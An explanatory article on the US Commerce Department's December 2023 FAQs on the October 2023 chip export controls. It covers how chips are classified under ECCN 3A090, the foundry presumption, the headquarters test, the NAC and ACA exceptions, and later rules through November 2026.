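# The BIS FAQs on the October 2023 advanced computing and chip equipment rules

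## What the FAQs are and which rules they explain

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Its binding rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). On October 17, 2023, BIS released two sets of amendments to the EAR, one on advanced computing chips and one on chipmaking equipment, both aimed mainly at China. About ten weeks later, it answered questions about them in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023).

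The FAQs are dated December 29, 2023, and the law firm Crowell gives that as the day of publication. *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, by Duffy, Slack and Coval of the law firm Fenwick, gives January 4, 2024, the day Export Compliance Daily reported on the FAQs in *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). The date on the document is safer to cite.

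There are 29 numbered questions in six parts. The question on measuring a chip's area splits into three, so BIS gives 31 answers in all:

| Part | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| I | General | 3 |
| II | Chip parameters | 3 |
| III | The license exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | 12 |
| IV | Supercomputer, advanced chip and equipment end uses | 5 |
| V | Activities of U.S. persons | 5 |
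| VI | Regional stability controls and overlapping classifications | 3 |

More than a third of the answers concern one license exception, and many of those are about filling in forms. Several other questions came from individual commenters, such as whether a control on equipment parts extends to screws and tubing. The last answer in Part IV is mislabeled VI.A5, which can confuse anyone looking up a citation.

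### Terms the answers take for granted

Exporting, reexporting or transferring an item that is "subject to the EAR" may require BIS's permission. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) changes who uses the item or what it is used for within one foreign country. In the FAQs, BIS quotes the definitions of export and reexport to show that "worldwide" controls do not cover shipments to the United States, since neither definition includes them.

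BIS interprets "transfer" broadly. In the chip rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS told a commenter that sending an item to a repair shop or handing it to another company for storage is a transfer. A technician's visit to the owner's site is not a transfer, as long as the owner keeps possession and control of the item.

Items made abroad can also be subject to the EAR. They can be covered if their US content exceeds a set share, or if they fall under the "foreign direct product" rules, which apply to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

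To find out which controls apply, an exporter looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. The first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, or 5 for telecommunications and information security. Advanced computing chips come under ECCN 3A090, and computers and circuit boards containing them come under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and even those need a license for some end uses and end users. An exporter applies to BIS for a license, which permits particular transactions. A license exception is a standing permission to ship without a license if the exporter meets stated conditions.

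### The controls of October 2022

Both 2023 rules revise an interim final rule that BIS released on October 7, 2022. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency has addressed public comments. BIS defended the format by arguing that a long delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

The 2022 rule created license requirements for advanced computing chips, computers containing them and supercomputer end uses. It also covered chipmaking equipment and the production of advanced chips in China, and restricted how U.S. persons could support that production, even with items outside the EAR. BIS cited military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance as its reasons, and singled out AI models trained on advanced chips as a means to all three.

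The original 3A090 covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia brought out two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with transfer rates below that limit, so they were legal to sell.

In January 2023 BIS applied the same controls to Macau. Its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2023) explain that Hong Kong has the same license requirements as China, while Macau remains a separate destination under the EAR.

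BIS counted 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and other firms would either miss their obligations or refuse lawful business out of caution. BIS disagreed, pointing to its briefings and FAQs, but it also rewrote the chip test to simplify the calculation.

### The two rules of October 2023

The Federal Register published both new rules on October 25, 2023, and most of their provisions took effect on November 17. (A third rule of October 17 placed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, BIS's list of named parties with extra license requirements. The FAQs do not deal with it.)

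BIS dropped the speed of data exchange as a test in the chip rule because it had learned that chips outside the 2022 control "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. In one reply to a commenter in the same rule, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter". This must be a mistake, because the amended 3A090 has thresholds only for total performance and performance density, and BIS (2022), an information page that BIS kept updating through 2023, lists the removal first among the parameter changes.

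BIS added a new test for performance density, which is a chip's performance relative to its area. It did so because, with a limit on total performance alone, a buyer who could not get one large chip could buy several smaller ones that together did the same work.

The 2023 rule also extended the 2022 license requirement for chips from China and Macau to more than 40 other countries (43 by CSET's count), most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS feared that companies there would buy chips for resale to China, and it was particularly concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. Its stated policy was still to presume approval for most applications from the added countries that are not under a US arms embargo. For those countries, the requirement mainly lets BIS see who is buying chips, rather than blocking sales.

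A license requirement that applies only to exports to listed countries doesn't cover a Chinese company that buys through a subsidiary in an unlisted country. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese firms were buying this way and were running datacenters outside China with controlled chips. It therefore began requiring licenses based on where a buyer is headquartered. According to CSET, BIS had never before used an end user's headquarters in this way to address circumvention.

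The equipment rule applied to fewer countries than the advanced computing rule. BIS added more types of chipmaking equipment to the control list and extended the license requirements, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

### Country groups and the missing country

Five of the EAR's country groups matter here. Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain countries on friendly terms with the United States.

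A country can be in more than one group. The 2023 chip controls apply to destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they are also in A:5 or A:6. As CSET points out, this excludes Israel, which is in D:4 and A:6, and Cyprus, which is in D:5 and A:6. Macau is not in D:5, which is why the rules repeat the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

One FAQ addresses why BIS's press release mentioned 21 embargoed countries besides China when Group D:5 lists 22 others. BIS answered that the missing country was Cyprus. Under a footnote to D:5, the State Department's official list of arms embargoes prevails wherever the two differ. Cyprus was still in the printed table, but the State Department's action had already effectively removed it from the group.

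BIS called Cyprus "effectively removed", which slightly overstates the change. The State Department provision that BIS quotes only suspends the embargo status from October 1, 2023 through September 30, 2024, so anyone using the answer after that has to check what the State Department did next. The answer made no difference for chips, since A:6 already exempted Cyprus. It mattered more for chipmaking equipment, where Duffy and colleagues describe the license requirement simply as covering D:5 and Macau.

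### How much weight an answer carries

BIS did not state what legal force the FAQs have, so readers have to infer their weight from how the agency treats them. The text of the EAR binds exporters, and BIS changes it by publishing a rule. An FAQ is BIS's interpretation of that text. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) describes the December answers this way and adds that US agencies have used FAQs to outline their regulatory and enforcement priorities. Exporters have good practical reason to follow the FAQs because BIS also enforces the rules.

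BIS treats guidance as distinct from regulation. The January 25, 2023 version of its FAQs on the 2022 rule explained which activities of U.S. persons needed a license. In October 2023, BIS wrote much of that explanation into § 744.6 of the EAR, describing the change as "partially codifying" earlier guidance, and the rest remained guidance.

One of the December answers addresses a gap in the regulation. A questioner had noticed that paragraph 4A090.b, meant for computers containing chips from the lower of the two performance tiers, was empty ("reserved"), although the eligibility paragraph for NAC referred to such computers. BIS replied that exporters should assess these computers against NAC's requirements anyway, and that it would revise 4A090.b.

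BIS refers people to a formal advisory opinion when the facts are too specific for a general answer. The opinion is its written response to a request that sets out the details. BIS recommends this in the FAQs for a research facility that makes only prototypes, because the answer depends on whether the work is "development" or "production". In the chip rule, it offered the same option to exporters unsure whether a company counts as a party to their transaction. An opinion can resolve a case that an FAQ leaves open, but only on the facts in the request.

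A later rule can make either kind of guidance out of date. One commenter on the 2022 rule cited advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009 and 2011 and asked how they applied to Chinese customers who rent supercomputing power abroad. BIS wrote that it was still evaluating a regulatory response, and it neither confirmed nor withdrew the opinions. It issued a rule on remote access three years later.

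A newcomer also can't learn the chip test from the FAQs. BIS explains which parts of a chip count toward its die area and quotes the definition of performance density. It does not restate the formula for total processing performance (TPP), which performance density depends on, or give any of the numerical thresholds. How strictly the EAR control a chip can depend on whether it is "designed or marketed" for datacenters, but the FAQs mention that criterion only in a list of what to include with a NAC notification. In the chip rule, BIS also promised a new FAQ on technology for computers that contain controlled chips, but the December document does not include one.

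This appears to be the only FAQ set BIS issued on the October 2023 rules. The two earlier sets on its information page, from October 2022 and January 2023, concern the 2022 rule. BIS made later clarifications by amending the EAR, beginning with a 166-page rule. That rule also clarified guidance from the previous year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024).

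### Later acts that change what the answers mean

The FAQs interpret the EAR as they stood at the end of 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces much of what has happened since. An exporter now has to read the answers together with these acts:

- April 4, 2024: BIS splits NAC in two, as a press release on Publicnow (2024) explains, and moves shipments that need no notification to a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).
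- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside AI chips, to the control list as 3A090.c.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips and some AI model weights; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give May 15 as the compliance date for most of it.
- January 2025: in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for datacenters unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.
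- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS changes its policy for reviewing license applications in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: an interim final rule that BIS (2026) had announced four days earlier takes effect. It restricts chips for datacenters that provide significant remote computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, restores the license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

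## Working out whether a chip is controlled

An exporter first checks whether the chip falls under ECCN 3A090, which depends on the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and whether it is "designed or marketed" for datacenters. The full entry appears in a February 2025 correction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS has since amended a note about foundries, but Morrison Foerster's overview of the November 2026 rule lists no change to the formula or the performance thresholds.

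The entry covers any chip with at least one digital processing unit, whatever its maker calls it. This includes graphics processors, neural processors, programmable logic and custom chips.

### Total processing performance

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the TPP formula has a 2. Datasheet figures in TOPS or FLOPS usually include this doubling already. When they do, the exporter multiplies them by the bit length without doubling again.

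The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32-bit form is therefore doing an 8-bit operation. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is about the same at either length. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

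If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. For example, a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 250 trillion at 8 bits has results of 1600 (100 × 16) and 2000 (250 × 8), so its TPP is 2000.

Some chips can also skip zeros in "sparse" matrices, and their makers often advertise the faster rate this allows. TPP uses the rate for dense matrices. Nvidia's L4, a small datacenter card, has an advertised 8-bit rate of about 485 trillion operations per second with sparsity. The dense rate is half that, so multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of about 1940, rather than the 3880 that the advertised rate would give.

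The exporter then adds the results for all the processing units. BIS assumes the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its product literature, even if speeds measured in practice are slower. BIS specified these details after commenters pointed out that the 2022 notes allowed several ways of doing the calculation.

### Applicable die area

Performance density is TPP divided by applicable die area. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package can contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, which have a raised structure rather than a flat one. Chipmakers generally use them at the 16/14-nanometer generation and below.

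The area on a product's specification sheet may therefore be the wrong number. A questioner raised this problem, and BIS answered with these rules:

- Static memory (SRAM) on a logic die counts, because the exporter measures the whole die.
- If logic dies are stacked, the area of every level counts.
- High-bandwidth memory does not count, because it is memory and not logic.
- Chiplets, the small dies that designers combine in one package, count only if they are logic chiplets with non-planar transistors.

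Someone also asked about a die that is only partly non-planar. BIS replied that it knew of no logic die that mixed transistor types, and invited concrete examples.

Including SRAM and stacked logic makes the area larger and the performance density lower, which helps the exporter. Leaving out memory and planar chiplets has the opposite effect. An exporter who miscalculates the area can therefore either overstate or understate the density.

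### The thresholds

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table, unless the datacenter exclusion described below applies:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS described the .a tier as covering the most powerful datacenter chips. The .b tier covers less powerful chips that a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems.

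For example, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 2000 might contain two non-planar logic chiplets of 300 mm² each, plus 500 mm² of high-bandwidth memory and planar silicon. Only the non-planar chiplets count toward the applicable die area, so the performance density is 2000 ÷ 600 = 3.33, and the chip falls under 3A090.b.2. An exporter who counted all 1,100 mm² of silicon would get 1.82, which is below every density threshold for a chip with a TPP of 2000, and would wrongly conclude that 3A090 did not apply.

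If the two logic chiplets are stacked, the correct area is still 600 mm². Counting only the 300 mm² they cover would be the opposite mistake. It gives a density of 6.67, which would wrongly put the chip in the .a tier.

Two kinds of chip fit the table awkwardly. The first meets both tiers. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5000 and a density of 4 meets 3A090.a.1 and also 3A090.b.2, which has no upper limit on TPP. Meeting the stricter tier matters because BIS excludes datacenter chips that meet the .a parameters from license exception NAC. The second kind has only planar logic, so its applicable die area is zero and its density can't be computed. The entry has no instruction for this case, but the TPP threshold of 4800 in 3A090.a.1 still applies because it does not depend on area.

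### The datacenter criterion

Meeting a threshold does not settle the matter. Under Note 2 to the entry, 3A090 does not apply to a chip that is not "designed or marketed" for use in datacenters and has a TPP below 4800. The same criterion helps determine whether a controlled chip is eligible for NAC, which allows some shipments after notice to BIS. For a chip that meets one of the thresholds, there are four outcomes:

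| Chip | Designed or marketed for datacenters? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| .a or .b, TPP below 4800 | No | Outside 3A090 |
| TPP 4800 or more | No | Eligible for NAC |
| .b only | Yes | Eligible for NAC |
| .a | Yes | License only |

Chips in the two NAC rows can also qualify for Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), a counterpart to NAC that requires no notification. "License only" means that neither exception is available. The February 2025 entry also listed exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule for .a chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS rescinded several of these in November 2026 but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing.

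A chip counts as a non-datacenter chip only if it is neither designed nor marketed for datacenters. If a company designs a chip for games and then markets it for datacenters, it counts as a datacenter chip. The test depends on how the chip is designed and marketed, not on what a particular buyer does with it, although separate end-use controls can still apply. The evidence BIS requires with a NAC notification is consistent with this reading. The exporter must include a datasheet or other document showing how the item is designed and marketed, in particular whether it is for datacenters or consumers.

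Under Note 4, a chip that Note 2 excludes does not bring a larger product containing it into 4A090, which covers computers, or into a ".z" paragraph. The ".z" paragraphs appear in some other entries and cover items that also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters.

BIS wrote that Note 2 was meant to keep the control from covering more and more non-datacenter chips. Note 2 can only partly do this, because the 4800 limit is fixed and more consumer chips will exceed it as they get faster.

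### Five Nvidia chips

The table below applies the test to five chips, using widely reported specifications. The figures are approximate, and the results are calculations, not BIS classifications. An exporter would need to confirm the specifications with the manufacturer.

| Chip | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | For datacenters? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1940 | 294 | 6.6 | Yes | License only |
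| RTX 4080 | 3120 | 379 | 8.2 | No | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | 5285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | Eligible for NAC |
| RTX 4090D | 4707 | 609 | 7.7 | No | Outside 3A090 |
| H20 | 2368 | 814 | 2.9 | Yes | Below the thresholds |

The L4 and the RTX 4080 both exceed the limits in 3A090.a.2. The L4 needs a license because it is a datacenter product. The RTX 4080 is outside the entry because it is a gaming card, even though it has about 60% more processing performance than the L4 and a higher performance density.

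Whether a gaming card is controlled depends on the TPP limit of 4800. The RTX 4090 exceeds it. Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China with the same die but fewer active cores, which puts its TPP about 2% below the limit. Performance density does not change the result for either card.

The H20, which Nvidia also made for China, is a datacenter chip, so Note 2 can't exclude it. It is outside 3A090 because its TPP of 2368 is just under the 2400 needed for 3A090.b.1, and its density is below the 3.2 needed for 3A090.b.2. Its large die keeps the density that low, since a chip with this TPP needs more than 740 mm² of logic to stay below 3.2.

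The government later restricted the H20 without changing these thresholds. Nvidia disclosed on April 15, 2025 that officials had told it on April 9 that it needed a license to send the H20 to China and other D:5 countries. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licenses.

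BIS can impose a license requirement by notifying a company directly, so a chip outside 3A090 can still need a license. The H20 case also exposed a weakness in the test. TPP measures arithmetic performance, but running a trained AI model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read from memory, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which has a much higher TPP. In January 2026, BIS adopted a policy for reviewing license applications that covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits affect how BIS treats an application, not whether a chip falls under 3A090.

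### Industry's objections

The entry does not define "designed or marketed" or "datacenter". In the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public how to define non-datacenter chips more specifically for the exclusion. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US chip industry's trade group, responded in January 2024 with several proposals.

The group suggested defining a datacenter as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through complex network, computing and storage infrastructure. It wanted to separate datacenters that train AI models for many tenants from "edge" equipment that runs models closer to users. But a company that trains only its own models in its own building could argue that access is not shared. The definition also leaves unclear when a chip is "marketed" for such a facility. As an alternative, the group suggested technical limits like those in the EAR's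 definition of a supercomputer.

The association also asked BIS to exclude mass-market chips, meaning those that shops sell from stock without restriction and that users can install without much help from the supplier. Exporters could apply that test more easily than one based on design and marketing. But it could remove powerful gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 from 3A090 entirely, and BIS would then lose the chance to review shipments of them to China.

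Another complaint concerned chips like the L4. The Semiconductor Industry Association saw no national security reason to deny NAC to a datacenter chip with a TPP below 4800 just because its density is 5.92 or more. It argued that BIS already treats chips below 4800 as less powerful. The argument is reasonable for a single chip, but the density test is meant to cover small, dense datacenter chips that buyers can combine.

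BIS had adopted none of these proposals in the entry by February 2025. It had still not defined either term, and exporters still could not use NAC for datacenter chips in 3A090.a.2.

### Memory becomes a controlled item

The FAQ answer on high-bandwidth memory is still correct for calculating density, but the memory itself can now fall under 3A090.c, which BIS added in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

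The test for memory is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimeters. Anything above 2 is controlled. For example, a 110 mm² stack with a bandwidth of 800 gigabytes per second scores 7.3. The test applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's official standard for high-bandwidth memory.

Paragraph 3A090.c does not cover memory packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. A finished AI processor is therefore assessed on its TPP and performance density, even if it contains memory that would be controlled on its own. The paragraph does cover memory attached to a logic chip that serves only as the memory's control interface. License Exception NAC is not available for 3A090.c items, which have a separate exception called HBM.

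### The presumption for foundries and packaging companies

Most exporters can classify a chip from its specifications. Since January 2025, two kinds of company have had to start from a different position: foundries ("front-end fabricators" in the EAR), which make chips to other companies' designs, and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test them. BIS presented the change as a response to public requests for more due diligence procedures.

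When one of these companies exports an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for datacenters. The term broadly covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, so the presumption can apply to a chip whose real TPP is far below 1600. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out that without the datacenter presumption, many chips would qualify for the exclusion. The presumption does not apply to other exporters, such as distributors.

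The 2025 rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to overcome it:

- **Designer's attestation:** an approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other statement of TPP and density showing that the chip is not in 3A090.a.
- **Foundry's transistor count:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
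- **Packaging company's transistor count:** an approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

A statement from the end user or another party to the sale is not enough to establish whether a chip is controlled. BIS keeps lists of approved designers and OSATs, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no such list for foundries.

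A company can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into each square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million and the die is 250 mm², the estimate is 25 billion, which is below the limit. This method may overstate the count, so in close cases the company can use the chip's design file instead.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text sets no higher limit for 2028. Another paragraph of the same note appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it requires companies to presume that chips with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are controlled, which contradicts the two transistor-count routes.

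Authorized status is a temporary alternative to approval. It is open to designers headquartered in Taiwan or a Group A:1 or A:5 country, as long as they are not located in Macau or a D:5 country and have no ultimate parent headquartered there. They must also agree to give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS. After December 31, 2026, a designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies. BIS (2026) moved this cutoff from the original date of April 13, 2026.

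BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, the rule closed both transistor-count routes if the designer is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, leaving only the designer's attestation. The same applies to designers in the five countries that the rule newly placed under a license requirement, including Singapore and Malaysia.

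According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips with transistor counts kept below the limit. It also affects legitimate small designers, who had been the main users of these routes because they lacked approved status. Under the 2025 definition, a designer headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia cannot be "authorized", since neither country is in Group A:1 or A:5. Such a designer now needs BIS's approval before a foundry can treat even its modest advanced-node chips as outside 3A090.a.

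## Checking the buyer and notifying BIS

After classifying a chip under 3A090, the exporter has to check where it is going and who is buying it, because either can trigger a license requirement. If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the exporter needs a license even when the chip is going to a third country such as Germany. For some chips, the exporter may be able to use a license exception instead.

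### The headquarters test

BIS introduced this test on November 17, 2023, in § 744.23(a)(3), among the EAR's controls on end uses and end users. It applied when an exporter had "knowledge" that a chip was for such an entity. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids learning them. An exporter who sees signs of a Chinese parent company and decides not to ask therefore takes a legal risk.

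The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. If a Singapore buyer belongs to a Dutch holding company that belongs to a group based in Beijing, the buyer counts as headquartered in a D:5 country, even though its immediate parent is Dutch.

The headquarters of the company at the top can be harder to identify. BIS did not settle on a definition of "headquartered" in 2023 and asked for public comments on the term. A company might be registered in the Cayman Islands, with its executives in Singapore and most of its staff in Shenzhen, so its headquarters could be placed in any of the three. Joint ventures are also difficult, because a company with two equal owners may have no single ultimate parent.

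BIS applies a separate majority-ownership test when it reviews license applications. In April 2024, BIS set out a presumption of approval under § 744.23 for an end user headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, unless an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country is its majority owner. The presumption does not change whether the exporter needs a license.

### The dispute over a gap

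In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) moved the headquarters test for .a chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6 and made it part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new compliance requirements. Exporters then had to work out whether the older headquarters test, now in the same paragraph as the worldwide requirement, still applied to .a chips.

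BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the requirement had continued to apply to all destinations outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement policy covered .a chips only if they were not for entities headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. The 18-month figure is hard to match to the dates, since the guidance came about sixteen months after the AI Diffusion Rule and only about a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

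BIS has a reasonable legal argument, since it had suspended only *new* requirements and the headquarters test dated from 2023. But exporters could easily have misread the situation, because the text of § 742.6 did not show which requirements BIS was enforcing. Morrison Foerster also says it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid.

BIS also said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of the chips they already had. It did not promise to overlook past unlicensed exports, and it referred readers to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

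### What changed in November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the worldwide requirement and kept the headquarters test. It restored the requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Singapore and four other countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

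An exporter to the five added countries does not need a license under the destination control if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Singapore datacenter owned by a US cloud company can therefore receive chips without that license, but one owned by a Singapore company needs the license.

The rule also restricts remote access. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent time on one in another country. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule, which BIS described as aligning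 remote access with the controls on physical shipments.

The new § 744.24 requires a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center providing significant computing power to entities headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both put the threshold for significant computing power at more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each.

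Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold calculation includes "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one facility. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold just by spreading the work across several buildings. The control also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a license.

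Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt. For other uses, BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license, or until February 17, 2027, by calendar count. After that they risk future export restrictions.

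Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS's earlier cloud opinions help explain why. An operator that rented computing power to a Chinese customer before November 2026 could point to BIS's published view that doing so was lawful, although that view did not excuse an unlicensed shipment of the chips themselves.

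### Choosing between NAC and ACA

An exporter who needs a license next checks whether an exception is available. NAC and ACA cover the same items: those in 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs, except datacenter items that meet the 3A090.a parameters. In its April 2024 rule, BIS divided shipments between them as follows:

| Shipment | Exception | Notify BIS? |
|---|---|---|
| Export or reexport to a D:5 country or Macau | NAC | Yes |
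| Export or reexport to a D:5- or Macau-headquartered entity elsewhere | NAC | Yes |
| Shipment to or within a D:1 or D:4 country, for other buyers | ACA | No |
| Transfer within a D:5 country or Macau | ACA | No |

The third row excludes D:5 countries and Macau, even if they are also in D:1 or D:4. General restrictions elsewhere in the EAR also rule out both exceptions for embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba.

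The split left it unclear whether either exception covers some transfers within a third country. In the explanation accompanying the rule, BIS wrote that ACA would cover in-country transfers to D:5- and Macau-headquartered entities. But the regulation itself, in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, excludes these entities from ACA in D:1 and D:4 countries, and NAC covers only exports and reexports. For example, neither exception clearly applies if a company in Vietnam transfers a chip to a Chinese-owned company there.

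That text, § 740.8 of the EAR, is marked as last updated on November 1, 2024. The November 2026 rule amends Part 740, which contains the section, so an exporter should check the current wording before using either exception. Morrison Foerster lists four main changes, and none of them is to NAC or ACA.

The five added countries are the main reason to check. Under the 2024 wording, ACA covers only D:1 and D:4 destinations and the transfers within D:5 countries and Macau. A Singapore-owned buyer in Singapore would then be unable to use either NAC or ACA, while a Chinese-owned subsidiary there could still use NAC.

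### Submitting a notification

Before shipping anything under NAC or ACA, the exporter needs a written purchase order. Commercial samples are exempt, but a sample going to China still requires a NAC notification. The exporter submits this through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system, at least 25 calendar days before the first shipment. In the FAQs, BIS asks for:

- the exporter's name and a contact
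- a description of the item, including its model name or number
- its TPP and performance density
- a datasheet or similar document showing how the item is designed and marketed
- the purchaser, end user, and intermediate and ultimate consignees (the parties who receive the goods)
- the volume, value and expected end use.

A reseller that doesn't know a chip's performance density can authorize BIS to ask the designer or manufacturer, though BIS expects to have the figure already in most cases.

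One notification can include up to six items, but BIS recommends limiting it to one model. It can have only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and BIS returns notifications that list more without acting on them. A distributor cannot be a party. These limits make NAC impractical for a company that wants to stock chips before it knows who will buy them.

BIS has 25 calendar days from registration to tell the exporter that it needs a license. If the exporter hears nothing, it still can't ship until it has checked STELA, BIS's tracking system. On the 25th day, STELA shows either confirmation that the exporter can use NAC, with a confirmation number, or an instruction to apply for a license. A lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event or a system failure lasting several days stops the 25-day count.

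Meeting the technical parameters does not guarantee confirmation, because BIS also reviews each notification for national security concerns. These can arise from the type of item, the quantity, the end user or the end use. For example, BIS might confirm an export of ten gaming cards to a design studio but not an export of ten thousand of the same cards to a company with military customers.

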